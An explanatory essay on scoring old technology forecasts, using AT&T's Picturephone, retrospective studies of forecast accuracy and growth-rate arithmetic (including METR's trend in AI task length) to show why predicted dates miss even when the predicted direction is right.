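# Why technology forecasts often get the direction right but the timing wrong

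## What a technology forecast claims and how its timing is scored

A technology forecast is a statement about what people will be able to build or will use, and usually about when. Governments use such forecasts to choose what research to fund, companies to decide when to build factories, and people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) to judge how long they have to prepare. Often, the technology in an old forecast arrived roughly as described, but years or decades earlier or later than predicted. Measuring that error takes care because one sentence about the future usually contains several claims, and it is often unclear which one the date applies to.

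AT&T's Picturephone, a desk telephone with a camera and a small screen, is a well-documented case. In the late 1960s AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, was preparing to sell it. In *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of the magazine of AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, executive vice president Julius Molnar predicted that the Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication "before the turn of the century". According to *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, a short history of the product in Invention & Technology, company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets, and in 1973 AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide.

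People did eventually adopt video calls. Pew Research Center's *Video Calling and Video Chat* (2010) found that 19% of American adults had tried one by that summer. In 2021, Pew found that 81% had been on one since the start of the pandemic.

So AT&T was right about something, and it helps to be exact about what. Its forecast had five parts:

- the event: people see each other while they talk at a distance;
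- the performance level: a black-and-white picture of about 250 lines, 30 times a second, on a screen of 5.5 by 5 inches;
- the place: offices in American cities first, homes later;
- the scale of use: the subscriber numbers, or in Molnar's version the displacement of the ordinary telephone;
- the date.

The predicted event happened, but AT&T set the performance level far too low, got the scale wrong for every year it named, and missed the date by decades. Later accounts disagree about what AT&T predicted. Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets, half the usual figure, in 25 cities by 1975, and Easton (1980), in *Viewdata*, recalled projections of a million users by the mid-1980s rather than by 1980. Scoring an old forecast requires the forecaster's own words, because a date misreported by five years changes the measured error by five years.

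### Five events that forecasts run together

Even with the original words in hand, "the video telephone will arrive" could refer to at least five different events.

The first stage is technical feasibility, when engineers know how to build the technology from parts they can obtain. A demonstration shows it working once, or under conditions its builders chose. First service is the start of deployment, when a working technology enters regular service and customers outside the laboratory can order and use it. Wide use comes after diffusion, the spread of a deployed technology through an economy. Economic effect comes when that use has changed prices, jobs or habits enough for somebody to measure the change.

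Decades can separate a technology's demonstration, first service, wide use and economic effect. Jonvallen's *The dream of the videophone* describes a 1927 demonstration in which Herbert Hoover, in Washington, spoke with the head of AT&T over a prototype videophone. The test system that AT&T built in 1956 still transmitted only one image every two seconds, according to the Early Television Foundation's *Bell Systems Picturephones*, and a complete experimental system followed in 1964. First service could be dated to 1964, when AT&T opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington at $16 to $27 for three minutes, or to 1970, when it began installing sets on customers' own desks in Pittsburgh. Wide use came some time after 2010. For economic effect, Molnar expected fewer shopping and business trips, less need for dense cities and perhaps an end to the growth of traffic jams, which is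 a much larger claim than predicting that telephones would have screens.

An invented technology shows how much depends on the choice of event. Suppose that in 1970 a forecaster writes: "Machines will prune our orchards by 1990." In 1979 engineers work out how a mechanical arm can find and cut the right branch, and every part they need is on sale. In 1989 a prototype prunes one row of apple trees, on a windless day, in front of journalists. A contractor offers the first paid service in 1998. Half of all orchards use the machines by 2015, and around 2022 economists can see the effect in farm wages. The forecaster can point to the newspaper photographs from 1989 and call the forecast almost perfect. An orchard owner who read the same sentence in 1970 and stopped training pruners would have run out of them about 25 years too soon. Neither of them has a date wrong. (The two would have the same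 quarrel about a self-driving car that had completed one chosen route.)

### Horizon, signed timing error and the 30 per cent rule

Two quantities are enough to describe the timing of a forecast. The horizon is the number of years between making the forecast and the date it names. The signed timing error is the actual date minus the forecast date. It is positive when the event came later than forecast, meaning the forecaster was too optimistic, and negative when the event came sooner. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when averaged. A forecaster whose dates are ten years too early half the time and ten years too late the other half has an average signed error of zero, despite being wrong by ten years every time. Scorers therefore also report the size of the error without its sign.

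These definitions follow *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which checked several hundred old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker. In Mullins's example, if a technology is forecast for 1990 and emerges in 1987, the forecast error is −3 years.

An error in years does not yet say whether a forecast was good. Three years is a bad miss on a forecast for the year after next and a fine result on one for the middle of the century. Mullins therefore scales the tolerance to the horizon. A forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the named date:

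|actual date − forecast date| ≤ 0.3 × horizon

A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a ten-year horizon. The margin is 30 per cent of that, or three years, so the forecast succeeds if the event occurs between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins uses that range as the window and measures the error from its midpoint.

Applied to the orchard forecast, with its horizon of 20 years and therefore a tolerance of six, the rule accepts anything from 1984 to 1996:

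| What "will prune our orchards" means | Year | Signed timing error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | 1979 | −11 | fails, too early |
| Demonstration | 1989 | −1 | succeeds |
| First service | 1998 | +8 | fails |
| Wide use | 2015 | +25 | fails |
| Economic effect | 2022 | +32 | fails |

The 30 per cent window is a convention, and Mullins calls it subjective. The window grows with the horizon, so a ten-year forecast fails if the event comes eight years late, but a thirty-year forecast still counts as a success. Equal success rates for short and long forecasts would therefore not mean equal accuracy in years.

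Mullins estimated that a person guessing at random would succeed under this rule about 21% of the time with the 30% window, 8% with a 10% window and 60% with a 100% window. Those figures assume that the event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, which is implausible for most technologies. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, writes in a footnote to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he does not find the baseline convincing.

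A larger difficulty is deciding what the forecaster meant, which the scorer must do before calculating any error. Mullins's team wrote a dictionary that defined "soon" as one to five years and "long term" as 11 to 25, and they considered "in the future" too vague to score. They counted a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as fulfilled, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 as not yet fulfilled. The dictionary did not resolve every case. In 1964, experts predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, but armies had had the bazooka since 1942. Taken literally, that is an error of −42 years, but the experts probably had some other weapon in mind, as the researchers suspected.

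Muehlhauser cites another 1964 forecast whose timing is hard to score because it doesn't specify the scale of use. It predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Judged by the growth of the internet, the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Molnar's prediction has the same weakness. Mullins's dictionary puts "by the 21st century" at 2000, and if "before the turn of the century" means the same, the horizon is 31 years and the window runs from late 1990 to the spring of 2009. If the event is most American adults having made a video call, it happened between 2010 and 2021, and the prediction was at least ten years too early. If a fifth of internet users is enough, the event falls just inside the window, because Pew Research Center measured that share in April 2009. If "displace"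 has its usual meaning, the event has not happened, because people still make voice calls.

### Why direction is easier to get right than the date

A forecast's direction is its claim about what will happen, apart from when. AT&T got the direction right with the Picturephone, but for decades no one could tell whether it had. After a disappointing first year, the company conceded that homes probably wouldn't widely adopt the device before the 1990s. In 1986, 22 years after the picture phone's public debut, the Los Angeles Times' *Service Costly, Transmitted Image Far From Perfect* described it as "still just a dream" and reported that inventors were still promising it.

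Others concluded that the idea itself was wrong. *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll's 1992 review of the Picturephone, judged it an impressive technical success but a market failure, and NYU's *The PicturePhone* quotes the view that there is "no need for face-to-face telecommunication". *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, written after another videophone flopped in 2000, agreed that most people do not want to see or be seen by the person they are talking to. *Prospects for video telephony* replied that Noll had overstated the failure, since costs were falling and people in recent trials had kept using their video phones.

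The second camp won. But consider what each side was risking. Nothing that happened in 1975, 1986 or 1992 could have refuted the claim that people would some day see each other on the telephone, because its defenders could always answer "not yet". The claim that a million people would subscribe by 1980 could fail, and on 1 January 1981 it had. A forecaster who leaves out the date can be proved right at any time and can hardly ever be proved wrong, so a long list of correct directions is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. (It is some evidence. The people who said "never" about video calls also took a position on direction, and they got it wrong.)

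A second reason is that the direction of a forecast normally concerns a broad class of technology rather than one product. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* separates AT&T's Picturephone from video telephony in general and points out that a whole class of services fails only if every member of it fails. The Picturephone ended in 1973 and AT&T's colour VideoPhone failed in 1992, but one later success, on computers and mobile phones, was enough to make the forecast of video telephony correct. Dates and sales figures tend to be forecast for a single product, so another product's later success can't make them right.

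Predicting the direction may also have required very little insight. Anyone could want a video telephone, and the British magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon of one in 1878, two years after Bell invented the ordinary telephone. To get the timing right, Molnar needed to know in 1969 how many years would pass before moving pictures became cheap to send, and had no way of knowing that.

A set of forecasts can look more accurate when their dates are ignored. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one of the first large forecasting exercises by questionnaire. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe how 82 experts answered successive rounds of questions and saw a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For each development, the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of happening. The median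 answer for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with a quarter of the panel answering before 1972 and a quarter after 1988. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reported that many of the predictions had come true, and listed artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translation without considering when each had been due. When Mullins judged forecasts from the same study by their dates, about one in six passed.

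That comparison is slightly unfair to the experts. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain year also sees a 50% chance that it won't have happened by then, so a single late arrival does not contradict the forecast. Only a set of such forecasts in which most of the events came late would show that the experts were too optimistic.

### Events that have not happened yet

In a collection of forecasts, some events may not have happened yet, so they have no actual date from which to calculate a signed timing error. Statisticians call this gap in the data "censoring."

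Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted that a new battery, a pocket translator and a household robot would all arrive in 2010. The battery came in 2009, an error of −1 year, and the translator came in 2013, an error of +3. At the end of 2026 there is still no robot. A scorer who averages only the two known errors gets +1 year and reports that the forecaster was nearly unbiased. But the robot is at least 16 years late. Including that minimum raises the average to +6 years, and the average will keep rising every year until the robot appears.

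Leaving out such events always lowers the average error, because the missing errors are the large positive ones. This makes a forecaster look less over-optimistic than the full record would. The distortion is worst for recent forecasts, whose late events have had the least time to occur. Mullins's averages leave these events out because only an event that has occurred can have a timing error. The success rate counts the robot as a failure, which is one reason to read the two measures together. Using the median also partly corrects the problem, since the median of the three errors is +3 however late the robot arrives.

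No formula can settle whether the robot is late or will never come. If it is late, the forecaster got only the date wrong, but if it never comes, the direction was wrong too. In 1992 a scorer could not have known which was true of the video telephone, and Noll and his critics were in effect arguing about this.

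## How past forecasts scored on events and on dates

Researchers have scored several large collections of old forecasts, finding accuracy rates from 3% to 89%. The rates vary partly because some forecasters were better than others, and partly because the researchers defined "correct" differently, especially for forecasts of events that happened later than predicted.

### Experts and trend lines

In a study for the US Department of Defense, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, horizon, field and place of origin, and found that only method and horizon were associated with accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods rather than judgment and when they had shorter horizons. The sample was 310 forecasts with verified outcomes,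 according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Under the 30 per cent rule, the success rate was 38 to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018).

Fye and colleagues also looked at events and dates separately. Asking experts produced the most forecasts whose events happened, while quantitative methods did best on timing. This is plausible because an engineer knows which projects are feasible and who is working on them, but a delivery date also depends on budgets and customers.

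A later study by the same company doesn't bear it out. For Mullins, Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, published between 1964 and 2000, that looked at least ten years ahead. One only repeated other people's forecasts. The other 16 yielded 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, and the team established what had happened for 435 of them. About 35% passed the 30 per cent rule. (Only 128 of the 435 were about technology, and 37% of those passed. The rest concerned population, the economy, energy and the environment.)

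The table covers the five methods with enough forecasts to compare, after Mullins removed 12 forecasts with extreme errors. The error columns include only events that happened.

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Passed the 30 per cent rule | Average error, ignoring sign | Average signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years | +0.6 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years | −0.4 |
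| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years | −1.4 |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years | −0.8 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years | −6.3 |

Expert opinion comes last on dates, as expected, but it also comes last on events, where Fye and colleagues had found it strongest. The sample may explain this, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 questionnaire, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA report on space technology. The table therefore compares documents almost as much as methods. RAND's panel had to predict dates for developments such as general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, which would have been hard by any method.

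Mullins also reports that every method beat a random guess, but the results don't support this for expert opinion. Experts scored 17%, against 21% for a guess. The statistical test could show only that a method did worse than guessing. The experts' score was not far enough below 21% to show that, but that doesn't mean they beat a guess.

This time, longer horizons did not lower the success rate. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The same company, applying the same rule, got 14% for long-range forecasts from one set of documents and about 35% from another, so neither figure is safe to use as a general success rate for them.

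### Whether missing events hide lateness

Both studies found that forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late. This seems to contradict the common belief that forecasters are over-optimistic, so it matters which forecasts the finding covers.

Mullins could calculate a signed timing error for 236 forecasts. Together they average about −1 year, meaning that the events came a year sooner than forecast. The other 187 forecasts in the analysis have no timing error. In most cases the event simply had not happened. (In others the forecast said that something would stay as it was, and the team looked for no date if it didn't.)

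A rough calculation shows how much lateness this censoring could hide. Most of the documents looked no further than 2000, and an event due in 2000 but still missing when Mullins reported in 2018 was at least 18 years late. If all 187 missing events count as exactly 18 years late, the average error moves from one year early to about seven years late. That figure is too high if many of the missing events were growth rates or population shares, which should not count as still pending, and too low if many are inventions that will arrive in 2050. The median does not depend on the choice of 18 years. If every missing event ranks as later than those that happened, the median forecast of the whole set has a larger error than about nine-tenths of the forecasts Mullins measured.

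So the even split between early and late applies only to events that happened, and someone relying on a forecast today can't know whether its event will be one of them. Fye and colleagues' similar finding probably needs the same qualification, since the company developed its measures in those earlier studies.

Of the 12 forecasts that Mullins removed, nine were for events that came early and three for events that came late, although none of the nine was a technology that surprised its forecaster by arriving decades early. Five of the nine events, including the bazooka, had happened before anyone made the forecast, so the scorers had most likely misread those forecasts. The other four concern population, the labour force and temperature. Two of the three late events are technologies.

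Censoring also makes the record of TechCast, an online panel that has forecast technologies for many years, look better than it is. KMWorld's *The Future of the Future* includes the project's own statement that its forecasts vary by about three years either way, and that several technologies arrived roughly within that band. The variation among forecasts measures how closely successive panels agreed, and they could agree while all being wrong. The arrivals include only technologies that have already appeared, so they leave out any that were overdue.

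### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight grade them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, sets out the five grades:

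1. Bingo: a remarkable prediction that has come true
2. Okay: a good prediction that has come true
3. Not Yet: it hasn't come true, but still could
4. Oops: a plain mistake
5. What?: a baffling prediction

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% of forecasts met that standard. In computers and communication, about 80% did, while no other field got above 50%. The panel gave some of its best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of its worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

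A panellist who chose "Not Yet" rejected only the forecast's date, and thought that the innovation might still come after 2000. Yet if all eight members chose it, the forecast scored 3 and failed, just as hibernation did. The 45% therefore measures events and dates together, and understates how often Kahn and Wiener had the direction right. Averaging can also make a forecast look too successful. Four grades of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" average exactly 2, so a forecast could count as accurate when half the panel thought that it hadn't happened.

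Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list alone and distinguished more clearly between whether an innovation arrived and whether it arrived on time. He judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. If "close" mostly means late, Kahn and Wiener got the direction right about three times in four and the date right about half the time. Neither grading can show which forecasts were too pessimistic, because an innovation counts as having occurred by 2000 whether it arrived in 1970 or 1999.

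Fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts came true on time, though they had expected to do much better. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they probably shared 90 to 95% of those opinions. A second list had 25 innovations that they thought substantially less likely, at even odds "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser points out that the top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each of the hundred likelier than that.

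### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the highest scores. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel, and asked ten Army scientists to grade each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average grade was 0.76.

They then asked whether each statement named a field that had made significant progress and still attracted research money, even if the system itself was not ready. Of the 81 statements, 72 (89%) did. The difference of 13 percentage points is one of the few direct measurements of how much better forecasters do when the date no longer counts. The test is lenient, though, because researchers can make progress every year for decades and never produce anything a soldier can use.

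The test behind the 0.76 score was lenient too. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. A forecast of demonstration or first service is much easier to fulfil than one of wide use. When a source said something was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti deleted the condition, which made the test harder. But they also left out statements too vague to judge. And because they published in 2018, the graders were judging forecasts for 2020 two years early.

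Kott and Perconti contrast their score of 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-horizon forecasts. Much of that gap could come from different scoring rules. Suppose a forecast made in 1995 predicts a technology for 2020, and the technology arrives in 2005. The forecast fails under the 30 per cent rule, because the window opens only in mid-2012, but it passes under the rules of Kott and Perconti's military study.

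Across the studies, forecasts about computing and related fields were more accurate than others. Military forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about guns, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Albright's panel found a similar divide. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Albright suggests that computing already showed steady trends of rising capability and falling cost by 1967, which would have given those forecasters something to extrapolate.

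### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

In 2022 two writers reviewed the records of well-known futurists and reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to collect predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions that looked 30 years or more ahead, about half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this record was fine. Dan Luu, who writes about computing, worked from a Wikipedia list of futurists and scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% for accuracy, Patrick Dixon at 10% and Michio Kaku at 3%.

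They had scored different people, which accounts for part of the gap. Luu accepts that, even on a strict reading, the three novelists did significantly better than the futurists on the list. The rest of the disagreement is about scoring.

The most important scoring choice is how to count near misses. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the last group out of the calculation. Luu also leaves out ambiguous predictions but counts near misses as wrong. Suppose a futurist makes ten predictions, of which four come true on time, four are wrong and two come true a few years late. The score is four out of eight, or 50%, by Karnofsky's method and four out of ten, or 40%, by Luu's. The gap between the two scores grows as more of a forecaster's errors are in timing.

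Arb and Luu also differ over what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as correct some statements that something "may well" happen. Luu doesn't score these because they can't turn out false. Luu also declined to score statements that an existing trend would continue, such as one that the effects of pollution would become more apparent.

A third difference is in how the grades were counted. Volunteers had graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from true to false, and Karnofsky used a summary in which 12% of all the grades were "true". Luu objects that the volunteers chose which predictions to grade, so this percentage is a poor measure of how many predictions were true. When the grades for each prediction are averaged, only three of the 105 are closer to "true" than to "weakly true". Luu is right about the percentage, but averaging is also a harsh test, because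 a few low grades can pull a prediction's average down. "True" was the most common grade for 14 of the 105.

Kurzweil's own figure, for a different set of 147 predictions, is 86%. It includes 12 that were out by a year or two.

Luu concedes that someone whose bold predictions all came true ten years late would have useful insights, despite losing every bet. But Luu points out that Kurzweil's successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that the economy would not collapse, while his bold ones failed. That is a fair answer about Kurzweil. As a general method, however, counting near misses as misses treats an event that happens two years late the same as one that never happens. This suits readers who must act by the predicted date, but those who want to know whether futurists can see what is coming need late events counted separately. Neither Karnofsky nor Luu reported how late the events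 were.

Luu did score one forecaster both ways. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. As written, they earn 4.5 out of nine. For direction alone Luu would give seven or eight. Three other sets of forecasts allow a similar comparison:

| Forecasts | Right on event and date | Right with the date relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| 435 long-range forecasts (Mullins) | 35% | 57% |
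| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (Hines) | 49% | 74% |
| Yegge's nine predictions (Luu) | 50% | 78–89% |
| 81 military forecasts (Kott and Perconti) | 76% | 89% |

Relaxing the date was bound to raise the scores, so only the size of the gap is informative. The gap ranges from 13 to nearly 40 percentage points. The second column also uses a different standard in each row: the event happened at any time, it was "close", the direction was right, or the research still looked promising.

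### Why Muehlhauser learned little from these studies

Despite Mullins's results, Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that it is hard to learn much of value from old forecasting exercises. Vague wording is one reason, but precise forecasts can also be hard to check. For example, one forecast from 1967 was that there would be 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

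Forecasters also rarely put a number on their confidence. Getting half of their predictions right is an excellent result if they gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one if they gave each 90%. The difficulty of the predictions matters as much, since anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Scorers usually have no baseline for judging difficulty, such as a poll of educated people from the same year.

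Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters tried very hard to be accurate. Many exercises had no plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent ones ever checked them. No one randomly assigned forecasters to methods, so a better score for trend extrapolation doesn't show that extrapolation caused it. The RAND and NASA documents in Mullins's sample are a good example of this problem.

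The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts avoid most of these faults because they use precise questions and stated probabilities. But the results Tetlock published in 2005 mostly covered horizons of five years or less. It is also unclear how far any such record applies to a different kind of forecaster asking a different kind of question. This was Muehlhauser's last worry about using such a record to guide grants.

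These objections most weaken single accuracy percentages and rankings of methods. Comparisons within one set of forecasts, graded by the same people, are more reliable, but differences in difficulty can still skew them. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts about computing may have scored well partly because they were easier than their forecasts in other fields.

### Testing Amara's law

Amara's law, usually credited to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, is that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Applied to dates, it implies that events will come later than predicted in short-range forecasts (a positive timing error) and earlier than predicted in long-range ones (a negative error).

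These studies give the law little support. Mullins plotted signed timing error against horizon and found no trend, but the sample has no horizons shorter than ten years, so it can't test the first half of the law. Fye and colleagues did include short horizons, and found that the forecasts they studied, as a whole, didn't tend to be too early or too late.

The RAND panel's answers look like better support for the law. The experts were forecasting decades ahead, and the events that happened came six years earlier than forecast on average, as the law's second half would suggest. But two-thirds of the panel's events had not happened. If those events are merely late, the experts were too pessimistic about some technologies and too optimistic about a larger number of others. Scoring only the events that have happened reveals the pessimism first, because early events can be scored sooner than late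 ones.

A proper test of Amara's law would need different data, because the law is about the size of a technology's effects and these studies mostly recorded whether and when something happened. A forecaster could name the right year for the first home computer without knowing what people would do with it. The studies may also leave out the largest underestimates. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of their sources had predicted, and they note that this gap is common in the forecasting literature.

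## Why small errors in level and rate become large errors in date

In Mullins's sample, extending a measured trend predicted dates better than any other method, but about half of those forecasts still missed the 30 per cent window. This is partly because the predicted date is very sensitive to the numbers used to calculate it, so a forecaster who understands a technology and measures its progress fairly well can still be wrong by a decade.

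### The arrival time of a steadily growing quantity

Suppose orchard owners care most about how many trees the invented pruning machine prunes between faults. Today it manages 10. The forecaster believes that this number is growing by 40% a year and that owners will buy the machine once it reaches 1,000.

Call the present level L₀, the threshold L\* and the continuous growth rate g. After t years the level is

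L(t) = L₀e^(gt)

The machine arrives at the time T when this equals L\*. Dividing both sides by L₀, taking natural logarithms and dividing by g gives

T = ln(L\*/L₀) / g

At 40% growth a year, g is ln(1.4), or 0.336. The threshold is 100 times the present level, so T is ln(100)/g, which is 4.61/0.336, or 13.7 years.

Now suppose that owners really want 10,000 trees between faults, or that the number really grows by 25% a year, or both:

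| True distance to the threshold | True growth a year | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 40% | 13.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 40% | 20.5 years |
| 100 times | 25% | 20.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 25% | 31.0 years |

Each mistake alone adds about seven years, but together they add 17, because the extra improvement the machine needs also happens at the slower rate. Under the 30 per cent rule, the window closes after 17.8 years, so the forecast fails in every row but the first. The direction is still the same in all four rows, since owners eventually buy the machine.

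The forecaster could get the direction right knowing only that g was above zero and that nothing would stop the growth before it reached L\*, but the date depends on the actual values of L₀, L\* and g.

### The cost of a wrong threshold in slow and fast fields

If the true threshold is k times the assumed one, the logarithm in the formula becomes ln(k) + ln(L\*/L₀), and the arrival moves back by

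ln(k) / g

Overestimating the present level by a factor of k makes the forecast date too early by the same number of years, however far away the threshold is. That number depends heavily on how fast the field is improving.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated that speed for nearly everything people patent. They sorted about five million American patents into 1,757 fields. The slowest, mechanical skin treatment for removing hair and wrinkles, improves by 1.9% a year, and the fastest, a kind of network management software, by 228.8%. According to ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute in Washington, more than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year. Treating these as continuous rates, as Singh and colleagues' own growth equation does, gives the following delays:

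| Improvement a year | Threshold really twice as high | Threshold really ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 36 years | 121 years |
| 12.5% | 5.5 years | 18 years |
| 228.8% | 4 months | 1 year |

In most fields, a forecaster who misjudges the threshold by a factor of two gets the date wrong by more than five years, though in the fastest-improving fields the error would be so small that hardly anyone would notice.

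The rates for particular fields are rough because Singh and colleagues had direct measurements of performance for only 30 technologies. They estimated the other rates from how central each field's patents are in the patent citation network, a measure that correlated well but not perfectly with the measured rates. The fastest rate is more than a hundred times the slowest, and that range matters more here than an error in any single field's rate.

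Forecasters can easily misjudge a threshold by a factor of two or ten, because often nobody has measured it. Orchard owners can't say how many faults they will put up with until they have used the machine, and developers of speech recognition found the same was true of their users.

### The cost of a wrong growth rate

The wait T is inversely proportional to the rate g, so halving the rate doubles the wait. A given error in the rate therefore shifts the forecast date by more years when the threshold is further away, but the effect of an error in the threshold doesn't depend on distance.

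*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. One system had reached 39 minutes, and this length had been doubling every 218 days. On that trend, month-long tasks were eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If the starting level had really been half as high, the date would have been 0.6 years later, and if each doubling had really taken twice as long, it would have been 4.8 years later.

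The rate also depends on which years the forecaster measures. METR (2026) updated these figures and found a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Eight doublings would take 4.3 years with a doubling time of 196 days and about two years with one of 89 days.

Even a well-measured rate can change, because it sums up causes that can change. An experience curve is a pattern in which a product's cost falls by a constant factor each time its makers double the total number they have ever produced. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested such curves on 51 products and technologies, and found that they forecast costs about as well as a plain trend over time. The two methods agree when production grows at a steady rate, as it roughly did for many of these products. They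 part company if orders dry up. When production grows half as fast, an experience curve implies that costs fall half as fast and the wait doubles, but a plain trend implies no delay at all. Past data in which production grew steadily can't show which is right. (Lafond and colleagues also gave their experience curves the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.)

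In the 2025 model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, provided AI does not speed up its own software research.

The formula fails if growth levels off below the threshold, in which case the forecast got the direction wrong too. Many products follow an S-shaped curve, improving quickly and then reaching a plateau. Singh and colleagues argue that the plateau usually belongs to one firm or one generation of a product, and that the best performance in the field keeps growing exponentially. If they are wrong about some field, that would be hard to tell from its early data, because the start of an S-curve looks exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of where the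 curve will flatten.

### Chance variation in the trend

The growth described so far is perfectly smooth. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) adds random variation by modeling the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost keeps falling from its new, higher level and does not return to the old trend line.

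A forecaster looking t years ahead estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it from today's level. Let s be the yearly noise, meaning the standard deviation of the shocks. The forecast can then go wrong in two independent ways:

- Future shocks accumulate. Each has a variance of s², so t of them have a variance of s²t.
- The estimated drift is slightly off. An average of m changes has a variance of s²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by t, which multiplies its variance by t² and makes it s²t²/m.

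Adding the two gives the variance of the forecast:

variance ≈ s²(t + t²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when t, the number of years ahead being forecast, is greater than m, the number of years of data. In a 20-year forecast based on ten years of data, error in the estimated rate therefore adds more uncertainty than future random variation does.

Farmer and Lafond's data on two technologies show how much the noise matters. The cost of transistors fell at a continuous rate of about 50% a year, with yearly noise of 24%. With 38 years of data, the standard error of that rate is about 4 percentage points. Moving the rate one standard error up or down puts the next halving of the cost between 1.3 and 1.5 years away. The cost of aluminium fell by about 2% a year, with noise of 8%. With 40 years of data, the standard error is 1.3 points, which is most of the rate. The same calculation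 puts the next halving between 21 years and nearly a century away.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They had cost records for 53 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

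The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could account for this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next, so that good years tend to follow good years. They chose the size of the carry-over to fit the errors, which makes the fit less impressive, though one value worked for almost all horizons from one to 20 years. The average carry-over measured in the individual technologies was much smaller and did not fit the errors well. Beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

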